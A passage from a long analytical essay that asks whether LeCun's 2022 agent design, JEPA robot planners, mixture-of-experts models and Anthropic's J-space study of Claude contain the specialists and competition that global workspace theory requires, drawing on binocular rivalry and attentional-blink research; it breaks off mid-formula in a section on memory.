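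Counting by part gives 31 specialists for a robot with three sensory encoders, one predictor of the outside world, one self-model, the dozen intrinsic costs from LeCun's examples, four critic terms and ten policy networks. The numbers of critic terms and policy networks are invented, since LeCun gives none. The count excludes the optimiser, the memory and the configurator. Dividing the cortex for as long as the pieces still qualified as specialists gave roughly a few dozen to a few hundred, so the robot falls near the bottom of that range. Someone who considers the intrinsic costs too trivial to include would count 19.

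I would not rely much on the total, since it depends mainly on how many policies and drives a builder chooses to add, and the design sets no limit. The mix of specialists is more informative. Of the 31, 26 produce a drive or an action, and only five provide information about the world. In the brain, by contrast, many of the known specialists are perceptual, including those for faces, motion and colour. Most of the competing contents in the psychological experiments are also things that people see or hear.

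*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a forum analysis, describes the agent as a set of specialised modules, all of them deep networks trained by gradient descent except the actor and the intrinsic cost. On that reading the agent has about five large networks: the configurator, perception, the world model, the critic and the memory. But the exception for the actor applies only to its optimiser. The actor's policy networks would also be trained, and they could make the number large.

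### What exists so far

Work towards the complete agent has concentrated on perception and the world model, using an approach LeCun named the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA hides part of its input and predicts a learned code for the missing part rather than its pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable details such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree.

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of video. They then froze the encoder, so that further training could not change it, and trained a separate predictor of about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the encoder's code for the scene after a robot arm makes a given movement. The cost is the distance between the predicted code and the code of a photograph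 of the goal. A search procedure called the cross-entropy method replaces LeCun's actor. It draws random actions, keeps the most promising and draws new ones around them.

The arm worked in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. It picked up a cup and placed it correctly in 80 per cent of trials, and a box in 65 per cent. But for each of these tasks, Assran and colleagues gave it three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The system pursued the first for four time steps, the second for ten and the third for four, regardless of its progress. In LeCun's design the configurator decides on subgoals, but here people chose them in advance.

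*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models (2026)*, by researchers at Meta, New York University and elsewhere, replaces the intermediate photographs with a second predictor that looks further ahead, plans in larger movements, and passes its first predicted state to the ordinary predictor as a subgoal. Given only the final photograph, the one-level system never picked up and placed either the cup or the box. With the second predictor, it succeeded in 70 per cent of trials with the cup and 60 per cent with the box. So one more world model can take over part of the configurator's job, at least for tasks that last a few seconds.

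*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) took this further. LeCun is one of the paper's authors, and some of the others work at AMI Labs. Their system has up to four levels, each with its own state encoder, action encoder and predictor, so the four-level version contains twelve trained networks. The top level plans towards the goal, and each level below plans towards the subgoal it receives from the level above. In a simulated maze that a four-legged robot has to cross, the system succeeded in 18 per cent of attempts with one level, 73 per cent with three and 63 per cent with four.

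The table compares the three systems with the 2022 design.

| Module in the 2022 design | V-JEPA 2-AC | Hierarchical planning | H-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Frozen video encoder | Encoder shared by both levels | One encoder per level |
| World model | One predictor | Two, at different timescales | Up to four |
| Intrinsic cost terms | None, only distance to the goal photograph | The same | The same, measured in each level's code |
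| Critic | None | None | None |
| Actor's optimiser | Search by random sampling | The same, at each level | Gradient descent at each level |
| Policy networks | None | None | None |
| Short-term memory | No separate module | No separate module | No separate module |
| Configurator | None, people chose the subgoals | None, the upper level sets subgoals | None, upper levels set subgoals |

These systems lack the parts that raised the count to 31, which were the drives, critic terms and policy networks. They therefore cannot react at all, and every action comes out of the planning chain. This also changes the world model's result on the tests, because its output is optional only if something else can act without it. The remaining parts are a good encoder and a predictor that depends on it, which make one clear specialist and perhaps a second. Assran and colleagues mention a policy network as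 a possible future way to speed up planning, which takes 16 seconds per action.

H-JEPA's twelve networks are harder to classify. VanRullen and Kanai take a learned code of its own as a sign that a module does a separate job. By that test, every level counts as distinct, whereas the two predictors in the earlier hierarchical system share a code and would count as one. Zhang and colleagues found that the codes do differ when they trained small test networks to read facts out of each level. The test networks could recover the robot's position at every level of the maze system, but the details of its legs became harder to recover higher up. In another simulated world, an object that moved independently also faded from the upper levels. The researchers found little of this effect in tasks where nothing moved much faster than anything else. Even where the levels differ, each can plan only after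 the level above it, so they look more like stages of one process than like specialists working side by side.

V-JEPA 2-AC also shows how a careless count could find too many specialists. It tries 800 candidate actions in each of ten rounds. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CriticJEPA*, whose planner is built on H-JEPA, that candidates can run in parallel even though the prediction for each one has to go step by step. The system can discard any run's result, and deleting one run would not disturb the others. If every run counted as a specialist, the robot arm would have 800 of them, and a faster graphics card would give it more. But one predictor produces all 800 from the same starting state, much as one belief module can put forward 40 beliefs, so they add to the number of items on offer rather than the number of specialists.

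Other groups have begun to add some of the missing parts. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models (2026)* makes learned policies the actions that a world model plans with, so planning means choosing among skills. Liu and colleagues added a trained network at each level of a frozen H-JEPA. The network generates whole plans for reaching the current goal, much like LeCun's idea of using a policy network to provide the planner's first guess. It does not act by itself, though, because the world model still selects every plan.

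### Does learning together make them one?

A critic can fairly object that LeCun's modules were never independent, because a single training objective trains them through one another. The perception module, for example, would learn to represent whatever helps the world model predict. Zhang and colleagues found a case of this when they moved H-JEPA from simulations to recordings of real robots, in which the room, the lighting and the objects changed from one episode to the next. The background hardly changes within an episode, so the world model could easily predict it. The encoder, which is H-JEPA's perception module, learned to represent the background and dropped the moving arm, and planning failed completely. They fixed this with an extra training signal that required the system to work out which action had connected two successive states.

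But the tests concern how a part works, and a part can learn from others without needing them afterwards. The policy networks are the clearest example, since they learn everything from the planner and then run without it. V-JEPA 2's encoder learned together with a predictor, and Assran and colleagues later used the frozen encoder to classify actions in videos and, combined with a language model, to answer questions about the videos. Brains are similar. The systems for recognizing faces and spoken words exchange signals for years as they develop, yet prosopagnosia can take away face recognition and leave spoken word recognition intact.

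Zhang and colleagues also ran something close to a survival test. They kept H-JEPA's upper encoders but switched off planning at the upper levels, so that the lowest level planned alone and the upper encoders only measured its distance from the goal. The three-level version then succeeded in 22 per cent of attempts, against 73 per cent for the full system and 18 per cent for a one-level system trained alone. The upper encoders still worked, but the system lost nearly all of the benefit of having levels. I read this as support for the reply, although the difference between 22 and 18 per cent is within the margin of error.

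The objection is stronger for planning, because gradients also run back from the cost through the world model to the actor at that stage, so the three modules are tied together when they operate as well as when they learn. Liu and colleagues measured the effect in H-JEPA's maze. They took 720 moments at which the robot had to plan, carried out the plans in the simulator, and compared the real distance from the subgoal with the predicted distance. The real distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first ten rounds of adjustment and then stopped improving. It was 23.4 after 90 rounds, although the predicted distance had kept falling, because the optimiser had found actions that the world model wrongly rated as good.

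The world model was better at ranking plans that the optimiser had not refined. When Liu and colleagues gave it eight plans that the optimiser had refined, it picked the best one 12 per cent of the time, no better than chance. With eight plans from the separate proposing network, it picked the best one 22 per cent of the time. Choosing among 100 such proposals, without gradients, reduced the real error to 20.2, lower than the optimiser reached after any number of rounds they tried. Builders can therefore cut the link that ties the modules together during planning, and in this maze the system worked better without it.

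## Can one large trained network contain specialists that nobody designed?

The counts so far cover only the parts that LeCun names, but training could create others. For example, the predictor in V-JEPA 2-AC might learn to use some of its connections for the gripper and others for the cup. That one module would then contain several specialists. Researchers have looked for such divisions mostly in image recognisers and language models. They have found plenty of division of labour, but it is much less clear whether the parts are separate enough to count as specialists.

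### How to look for a hidden specialist

The most direct method, borrowed from neurology, is to damage part of a network and see which abilities it loses. In *The LLM Language Network*, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used a test that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They gave 18 language models sentences and strings of made-up words, and identified the units that responded more strongly to the sentences. Switching off the most selective of these, at most about one per cent of all units, badly damaged the models' performance on language tests, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen units did little harm. A similar search found units for reasoning and for social understanding in some of the models but not in others.

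In 2022 Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained a single vision network to recognise both faces and objects, with nothing in its design to separate the two. Removing the filters that mattered most for either task mainly hurt that task, which is close to the pattern in prosopagnosia. The network separated other categories, such as food, less.

Researchers can also group units by what they do. Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues (2019) trained one small network on 20 laboratory tasks that involve remembering, comparing and deciding, and measured how much each unit's activity varied during each task. The units fell into clusters, and deleting a cluster hurt performance on the tasks that relied on it. Some clusters served a step shared by several tasks, so clusters and tasks did not match one to one.

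The remaining method tests whether two tasks use the same parts, and its results are less consistent. Jack Merullo and colleagues (2024) traced how GPT-2 Medium, an early language model, fills in the missing name in a sentence about who gave something to whom, and how it names the colour of an object in a list. The two tasks shared about 78 per cent of the attention heads involved (the parts that move information from one word to another). By contrast, Róbert Csordás and colleagues found in 2021 that their networks often learned the same operation twice, in different connections, instead of reusing it.

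### Networks with a router

Some networks have a division of labour in their design, though nobody decides what each part will do. In a mixture-of-experts network, a layer contains many small sub-networks called experts. A trained router scores them for each token (a word or piece of a word), runs only the best few, and adds up their weighted results:

output = g₁·E₁(x) + … + gₖ·Eₖ(x)

Here x is the incoming signal, E₁ to Eₖ are the chosen experts, and the g's are the router's weights. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 256 experts in a layer and runs eight of them for each token. Among working systems, this kind of routing is probably the closest to LeCun's idea that the configurator could switch sub-networks on.

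The "experts" in these networks are less specialized than their name suggests. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) tracked which experts three such models used to answer exam questions from many subjects. The same small group handled most of the input whatever the subject, and only peripheral experts handled particular fields. Similarly, the router in Mixtral, a 2024 model with eight experts per layer, distributed physics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy texts among the experts in almost the same proportions. But it tended to send particular word forms, and the indentation in computer code, to the same expert each time. OLMoE, with 64 experts per layer, showed more specialization by subject. When Robert Jacobs and colleagues introduced the method in 1991, their experts divided a set of vowel sounds among themselves.

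These experts also depend on one another more than they appear to in the diagram. When Zunhai Su and colleagues (2025) removed three of the more than 6,000 experts in the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, it began to produce repetitive, useless text. Builders also usually add a training penalty that spreads tokens evenly over the experts so that no hardware sits idle, which works against whatever division of labor would have formed by itself. The number of experts is therefore an engineering choice and a poor guide to the number of specialists.

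### How Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space

The most ambitious search so far started with the workspace rather than the specialists. On 6 July 2026 Anthropic published a study of its Claude models, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), with a plain-language summary, *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026). Gurnee and colleagues set out to find which of a model's internal states it could put into words if asked. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

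Claude is a transformer. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed table converts the list into a score for every word the model could produce next. Gurnee and colleagues asked how a small nudge to the list at a middle layer would change the list at the last layer, both at the same position and at later ones. They averaged the answer over positions and over 1,000 texts:

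J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the list at layer ℓ and position t. Multiplying J(ℓ) by the model's own word table gives one pattern per word at that layer. On average, the pattern makes the model more likely to use its word now or later. A pattern may promote a word in one text for reasons specific to that text, so averaging across texts isolates a general readiness to say the word.

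The J-space is the set of states made by adding together a few of these patterns, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. Meaningful content appears there only between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the layers. After that, the patterns only predict the next word.

Gurnee and colleagues then swapped one pattern for another. One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the J-space though it was in neither the question nor the answer, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new item 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5. To check that the J-space was special, they built a separate representation of each hidden step and split it into parts inside and outside the J-space.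 Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 trials, and swapping the outside part did so in 28 per cent, although the outside part carried most of the variation. When they also held the J-space fixed, swapping the outside part changed the answer in 6 per cent.

These interventions barely affected some abilities. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named French as the language of the passage and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence they had slipped in. *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face site, describes this as a case of two routes to the same fact, one automatic and one available for report.

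The contrast was even sharper for line length. Claude can break lines at about the right column, so something in it must track the number of characters in a line. When Claude was only continuing a text, number words were almost absent from the J-space, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When Claude was asked for the length of the line, number words appeared at 20 positions, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The pattern held across eleven passages.

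Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-space patterns at every position and ran fourteen tasks. Even the heaviest version of this removal left multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification and the extraction of answers from a text almost unharmed. Performance on translation, summarising, analogies and two-step reasoning fell well below that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Calling the surviving tasks "automatic" requires a little care, because they suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as the definition of the term. Under that definition, automatic tasks would survive by definition, and the experiment would only show which tasks are automatic.

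The study also looked for the limits the theory expects a workspace to have. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at any time, and only one or two at any single layer. Mixing the codes for two country names produced an in-between state in the early layers, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the layers, the state jumped to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, welcome this but still think ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

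### What reads from the J-space

A workspace needs components that read from it, and Gurnee and colleagues found them at several scales. Each layer contains a block of neurons that transforms the list at one position. These blocks amplified J-space patterns up to about ten times more than random patterns of the same size, and did not amplify the typical output of single neurons. A small group of attention heads also copied J-space patterns from one position to another unusually strongly and accurately. When the researchers switched off the top one per cent of heads by this measure, the model's most likely next word changed at only 5 per cent of positions, against 2 per cent when they switched off randomly chosen heads. But the rate at which the model could report a concept the researchers had planted in it fell from 54 per cent to 9 per cent.

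At the largest scale, whole operations read the pattern, such as finding a country's capital or its language. The researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" and asked for the capital, the language and the continent. Across sixteen questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the answer changed to fit the new item in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. So several operations can use the same pattern, though the effect is far from universal.

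None of this shows that the readers are separate specialists. The operation that finds a capital and the one that finds a language might be two circuits, or they might be a single look-up that takes the question as one of its inputs. Telling these apart would require disabling one operation and checking whether the other still worked, which the study did not do. Gurnee and colleagues write that they have no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of "clearly encapsulated modules". Dehaene and Naccache make a stronger claim, that a distinction between encapsulated modules and a workspace "appears with training". The experiments support the part of this claim about a workspace much better than the part about modules.

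The J-space did appear with training. It was already present when the model had learned only to predict text, before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant.

### The published criticism

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of responses invited and published by Anthropic, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long distinguish three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning in a way that others are not, and they think the study shows this. The second is that these representations form one connected stream, with common rules for what gets in and what happens next. They see signs of this but are not convinced. The strongest is that the stream is a workspace in the full sense of global workspace theory, which requires modules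 that do fairly sophisticated work on their own. They suggest that a language model may instead consist of many circuits that vary widely in sophistication and in how closely they are connected.

Butlin and his co-authors also say that broadcast is hard to define without modules. In the theory, a content goes to every module, so even a small computation that never receives it is part of a module that does. In a system with no clear modules, many circuits would neither read the workspace nor belong to anything that reads it, so "available to all" has no obvious meaning. They also worry that, because the method selects patterns for their effect on later words, the selected patterns should be influential inside the network anyway. They do not think this makes the findings trivial, and they don't object to the term "global workspace".

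In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel calls the J-space an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. According to the summary in *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, he argues that the study kept only the requirements of a workspace that naturally accompany the ability to report, and dropped most of the others. He is right about modules, a point conceded in the study's disclaimer. The charge of triviality is less convincing, because nothing in the definition of a reportable state guarantees that changing it will redirect a chain of reasoning while leaving fluent Spanish intact.

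Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of language models, reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He takes no strong position on the comparison with a workspace, but he suggests why a common code would arise. When a model processes the name Michael Jordan, it looks up basketball, Chicago and much else before it is clear which fact the text will need. Many later circuits might use "basketball", so it helps to write it in one standard form, much as programmers agree on a standard interface between parts of a program. By the same reasoning, Nanda expects that a concept which only one circuit writes and only one other reads may never take the standard form.

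### The four tests applied

The candidates that training produced do unevenly on the four tests for a specialist.

| Candidate | Own job | Overlaps with other work | Result optional | Survives without some others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face filters in a vision network | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, largely, when the object filters go |
| Line-length counter in Claude | Yes | Yes | Yes, it stays out of the J-space until a question needs it | Unaffected by swaps in the J-space, untested against other circuits |
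| Claude's operations for capitals, languages and so on | Yes | Unclear | Probably | Untested |
| One expert in a mixture-of-experts network | Seldom a recognisable one | Yes, with the few others the router picks | Yes, the router skips most | Not if one of the few essential experts goes |

The line-length counter is the most interesting of these because it also behaves as Baars said a specialist should. It does its job without the workspace, and the system can bring its result into the workspace when a new task needs it. Nobody at Anthropic designed it, and it is much simpler than a visual system.

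Parts of a trained network that do different jobs are not competing specialists if the network needs all their results. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how an earlier Claude model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and a later step combined the two into 95. The answer needs both results, so the pathways are two parts of one adder.

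### Is a division of function enough?

Critics can object that these hidden specialists share machinery. If 78 per cent of the attention heads behind one ability also serve another, damage to the first will often damage the second, and "independent" seems the wrong word. Dehaene and Naccache note that the J-space has no units of its own, since its patterns run through the same units that carry everything else. A transformer also lacks the barriers between specialists that made a workspace necessary in Baars's theory, since every layer can read everything that earlier layers have written.

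Defenders can reply that the theory is about what parts do, and that none of the four tests requires a specialist to have its own neurons. A network can keep many patterns in the same units without interference so long as only a few are active at a time. Dehaene and Naccache regard such details as largely irrelevant to whether a machine could process information consciously. They add that recordings from the prefrontal cortex suggest the brain may also use overlapping patterns, though they still think it likely that evolution favoured dedicated workspace cells.

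The line-length result seems to me the best evidence on the missing walls, and it favours the defenders. The count was in the residual stream, where every later layer could in principle read it. But the model's answer to a question about the count followed the version in the J-space, while the line break did not. So a circuit can have access to information in a code it does not use. This kind of isolation comes from the format of the information rather than the wiring, and a shared format could overcome it.

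Functions that share units can still count as separate specialists, but only if experiments show that disturbing one leaves the other intact. Experiments have shown this for faces and objects in a vision network, but not for the operations that read the J-space. The overlap in GPT-2 suggests that many apparently separate abilities may fail this test. Counting modules therefore probably undercounts the specialists in a large trained network, but nobody yet knows by how much.

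### What about world models?

Direct evidence on whether undesigned specialists form seems to be missing for the most important module in LeCun's design. The work on V-JEPA 2 and H-JEPA tested how well the systems plan and what their representations contain. Switching off planning at H-JEPA's upper levels came closest to a removal experiment, but it compared levels that the designers had built and did not look for divisions within a single predictor.

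The closest evidence comes from a 2024 study, cited by Dehaene and Naccache, in which Adam Karvonen examined a language model that had learned chess only from written lists of moves. He found that the model encoded the whole board and an estimate of the players' strength. A network trained only to predict what comes next can evidently learn to represent different aspects of its world. A specialist might produce or use a representation of the board, but finding that representation does not show that one part of the network handles the board while another judges the players.

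Anthropic's method would not transfer directly to LeCun's agent either, because it relies on a vocabulary of output words, and a JEPA predictor produces a code for a future state. Gurnee and colleagues expect a workspace's format to depend on what the system produces, so a model that generates images might develop a workspace with a visual part. By that reasoning, a shared code in a driving agent would form around predicted scenes or planned movements, if it formed at all. Nanda's argument gives some reason to doubt that it would. Outside the world model, mainly the cost terms use its predictions during planning, so the predictor has less need for a common format than a language model that may have to answer any question.

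## What has to compete for the workspace, and does anything compete in this design?

A system can have dozens of specialists, designed or learned, without any competition among them. The robot with 31 specialists would have no competition if each specialist passed its result to the next and the robot used every result. Global workspace theory also says that some contents enter the workspace and keep others out, and a diagram of boxes doesn't show whether that happens.

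### What makes it a competition

Suppose a driver's workspace holds two items and there are four candidates: a horn with a strength of 0.9, a road sign at 0.6, an itch at 0.4 and a half-remembered tune at 0.3. The horn and the sign get in. The itch and the tune stay with the specialists that produced them, and the driver can't describe them or plan around them until they win a place. This is a competition because there are more candidates than places, the candidates' strengths are on a common scale, and the losers are kept out.

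Without any one of these, the items don't compete. If the store had four places, all four items would get in. If the system couldn't compare a sound with an itch, it would need a fixed order of precedence. If it mixed all four items in proportion to their strengths, the tune would slightly affect every decision and no item would lose. A queue isn't a competition either, because every item eventually gets in. Nor is a filter set in advance, such as a rule that deletes all email from one address, because it would delete even an urgent message from that address.

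In the theory, a content's strength has two sources. Bottom-up influence comes from the specialists, as when the horn is loud, and top-down influence comes from what the workspace already holds. If the driver is looking for the turning to a hospital, that goal might raise the sign's strength from 0.6 to 1.0, above the horn's. Butlin and his colleagues require both influences, while VanRullen and Kanai discuss the distinction but leave it out of their conditions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also require both, but they are less sure that a conscious system would stop being conscious if it lost top-down influence.

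In the neuronal version of the theory, the competition ends in ignition, when one content suddenly takes over the workspace and suppresses the others. Two candidates that start at 0.52 and 0.48 end up at something like 1 and 0, and the winner then sustains itself for a while. Nothing in LeCun's planning cycle works this way, so anyone who treats ignition as essential can conclude that the design lacks the required competition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't treat it as essential, and they doubt that coherent action or efficient processing needs this particular kind of neural dynamics. A program that takes the top-scoring item also has a single winner.

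### Two pictures and one winner

The standard laboratory case of competition is binocular rivalry, in which each eye is shown a different picture and the person sees them alternately. Vanhoyland, Janssen and Theys (2025), in *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex*, recorded neurons during rivalry in four neurosurgical patients, who had five small grids of electrodes in a region that responds to shapes and objects. One eye saw a face and the other a place, for 10 seconds at a time in three patients and 24 seconds in the fourth. A decoder, a program trained to identify from the neurons' firing which picture the patient was seeing, began to signal each switch about 1.5 seconds before the patient reported it.

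The researchers also forced the switch. They showed the face to one eye for a second, then showed the place to the other eye, which made the face disappear from view. Eighteen neurons that preferred the face reduced their firing about as much as when the researchers actually removed the face, but the drop took longer.

The brain still represents the losing picture. *The No-Report Paradigm* describes an experiment in which Janis Hesse and Doris Tsao showed monkeys a face in one eye and a taco in the other. They avoided asking for a report, which can itself produce brain activity. Instead, they put a small cross on each picture and made the two crosses jump between corners in different patterns, so the cross that a monkey's eyes followed revealed which picture it was seeing. Neurons in the face areas changed their activity with what the monkey saw, but Hesse and Tsao's own paper, *A new no-report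 paradigm*, reports that face cells also encoded the picture the monkey was not seeing. As the theory predicts, a specialist keeps its result even though the result has lost its wider influence.

The two pictures can be of the same kind. In *Decoding internally generated transitions of conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex*, monkeys were shown a pattern drifting upwards in one eye and a pattern drifting downwards in the other. Their eyes reflexively followed whichever pattern they perceived, so the researchers could detect the switches from eye movements. Both eyes can also see the same image. *Bistable Percepts in the Brain* (Buckthought, Jessula and Mendola, 2011) used monocular rivalry, in which both eyes see a composite of two sets of stripes, one leaning left and one leaning right. The two sets still take turns at being clear, though the weaker set fades less than the suppressed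 picture does in binocular rivalry.

### The attentional blink

In the attentional blink, the two contents come one after the other rather than at the same time, as they do in rivalry. The review *Visual attention* describes a typical procedure in which letters flash past at ten a second, and at the end the viewer says whether there was a T among them. Viewers are almost always right, even when each letter stays on the screen for only 10 milliseconds. If they also have to look for an X, they often miss it when it comes 200 to 600 milliseconds after the T.

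*Attention Increases the Temporal Precision of Conscious Perception* describes an exception in which a second target that comes immediately after the first is usually not missed. According to the paper, the brain processes missed targets quite extensively, but they don't enter the final stage of conscious perception.

A bottleneck alone would only delay an item such as the X. The item is lost when something else takes the place it was waiting for. *The N400 component reflecting semantic and repetition priming of visual scenes* adopts an account in which an early stage handles any number of items in parallel and a later stage has little room. While the T occupies the later stage, the X has to wait, and the next letters in the stream can replace it before it gets in. *The Brain's Router* uses the same idea in a network model that had already simulated the delay people show when they respond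 to two signals in quick succession. To simulate a blink, the modellers followed the second target with a 100-millisecond burst of activity that competed with it.

Brain recordings also show signs of competition. In *Neural dynamics of the attentional blink revealed by encoding orientation selectivity*, people looked for two targets in a stream of striped patches tilted at random angles. Brain activity carried more information about a target's angle when people reported the target correctly than when they missed it. Non-target patches showed no such difference. The paper suggests that visual representations compete for access to consciousness. But *Distinct neural bases of subcomponents of the attentional blink* lists other explanations. Attention may be slow to move on from the first target, or the brain may suppress the distractors that follow the first target and accidentally suppress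 the second target too. On either explanation, the second target doesn't lose its place to another content, so the blink is weaker evidence for competition than rivalry is.

### Two contents or two specialists?

In all of these experiments, the rivals are things that people or monkeys see. The same motion system presumably processes both a pattern drifting up and a pattern drifting down. They compete because a single spot can't be drifting both up and down, and the number of specialists in the brain has no obvious bearing on that.

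Studies that use two senses support the same conclusion. Finoia, Mitchell and colleagues (2015), in *Concurrent brain responses to separate auditory and visual targets*, note that the blink often shrinks or disappears when one target is visual and the other is a sound. They take this to suggest a limit on how strongly contents inhibit one another across the workspace. The blink does occur when both targets are sounds, as in *Neuroelectric Correlates of Perceptual Awareness During the Auditory Attentional Blink*. The title of another study, *Restricted Attentional Capacity within but Not between Sensory Modalities*, states the pattern. Hearing can even help sight. According to *A phonologically congruent sound boosts a visual target into perceptual awareness*, people are more likely to notice a visual target when they hear a sound that matches it. If two contents from one sense compete harder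 than two from different senses, the number of contents matters more for competition than the number of specialists. Two incompatible readings of a scene would compete within a single visual system, while visual and auditory contents that agree would not compete.

One reply is that vision consists of many specialists, so when a face competes with a place, two specialists are competing. That is reasonable for faces and places, but for upward and downward motion it would require a separate specialist for each direction, and counting specialists would then be the same as counting contents.

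A better reply is that these contests may end before the workspace is involved. Yildirim and Schneider (2023), in *Neural Dynamics during Binocular Rivalry*, scanned three people and found that activity in the thalamus, a relay between the eye and the cortex, followed what they perceived. *Illuminating consciousness*, a review, concludes from work of this kind that rivalry starts early in visual processing. If the visual system resolves rivalry itself and passes on a single scene, the competition for the workspace is between vision, hearing, memory and other systems, which requires several specialists. There is some evidence for such competition. *Load-induced inattentional deafness* lists seven studies that found an attentional blink between sight and hearing, and five that found it only within one sense.

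The reply seems only partly right. Three people is a small sample, and thalamic activity could follow perception because the cortex sends signals back to the thalamus. Vanhoyland and his colleagues cite findings from monkeys in which only about 20 per cent of neurons in the first visual area of the cortex follow the perceived picture, against 60 to 90 per cent in the inferotemporal cortex, a later stage. That looks more like competition across several stages than competition that ends at the first. Zaretskaya and Narinyan (2014), in *Introspection, attention or awareness?*, add that the visual areas involved depend on the pictures, whereas activity in the frontal and parietal lobes, where Dehaene and Changeux locate much of the workspace, appears with every kind of picture. Their title refers to the continuing dispute over what that activity contributes.

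The reply also creates a problem for the theory's defenders. Rivalry is one of the theory's main pieces of evidence, and if it is resolved before contents reach the workspace, only competition between the senses remains, which experiments disagree about. The most defensible reading is that the theory requires more contents than the workspace has places for. Extra specialists help by supplying more varied contents, but they aren't what creates the competition.

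### Four places to look in LeCun's design

LeCun's agent has several parts whose outputs might compete. The table applies the three requirements to four of them.

| Candidates | More candidates than places? | Common measure? | Losers shut out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives in the cost module | No, every drive enters the sum | Yes, the cost | No |
| Action sequences in the planner | Yes, only one plan reaches the motors | Yes, the total cost | Yes, but only after the agent has fully evaluated them |
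| Entries in the world-state memory | No fixed limit | Yes, how well each matches the query | Partly, they contribute less |
| Policy networks that need the same motors | Yes, when they conflict | None given | Depends on a rule the design lacks |

The drives are the natural place to start, because a cost module with a dozen of them sounds like a set of rivals. LeCun's formula for the cost of a state s is

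C(s) = Σ uᵢ·ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ·TCⱼ(s)

with the hard-wired drives in the first sum and the learned ones in the second. The formula only multiplies and adds. It has no step that picks the largest term or drops the smallest, so unless its weight is zero, every drive has some effect on every decision.

Suppose a warehouse robot has three drives: avoiding a low battery, avoiding collisions, and curiosity, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Plan A takes the direct route to the charger, along a crowded and familiar corridor. Plan B takes a longer, wider route to the charger. Plan C ignores the charger and explores an empty hall. For simplicity, each drive gives each plan a single cost.

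| Plan | Low battery (0.5) | Collision (0.3) | Curiosity (0.2) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 8 | 0.5 + 1.8 + 1.6 = 3.9 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2.0 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 3.6 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 + 0.3 + 0 = 4.8 |

The robot chooses B, which has the lowest total, though no drive ranks it first. The battery drive ranks A first, and the other two rank C first. If only the most heavily weighted drive counted, the robot would choose A. If each drive proposed only its top-ranked plan and the strongest proposal won, B would not be a candidate. So the choice combines all three drives instead of selecting a winner among them.

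Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain that on Baars's view, which builds on the psychologist William James, a conscious goal automatically starts to recruit the means of carrying it out unless a conflicting conscious goal inhibits it. One goal blocks the other instead of averaging with it. LeCun's sum is not a competition for access, but that doesn't make it a bad way to run a robot. People compromise between motives too, and B is a sensible route.

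The plans come closer to competing. V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot-arm system, tries 800 candidate actions per round and carries out one. In that respect it resembles Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's competition function, which ranks beliefs and desires and keeps the best. That function also blends, because each item's score is a weighted mix of importance, relevance and recency, but it then selects between items. LeCun's drives correspond to these three criteria, since they are used to score the plans that compete.

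There are two reasons to doubt that this is a contest for the workspace. When the planner uses gradients, which is LeCun's first choice, it may only adjust a single plan, and earlier drafts of that plan don't compete with it. When there are many plans, the world model and the cost module process every one before the planner discards any, whereas in global workspace theory a content has to win before the rest of the system can work on it.

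**Memory entries.** The word "competitive" does appear in LeCun's description of the world-state memory. When a module sends a query, the memory compares it with every entry and gives each entry a share of the answer. One formula that LeCun suggests is

cⱼ = exp(mⱼ) / (γ + exp(m₁) + exp(m₂) + …)

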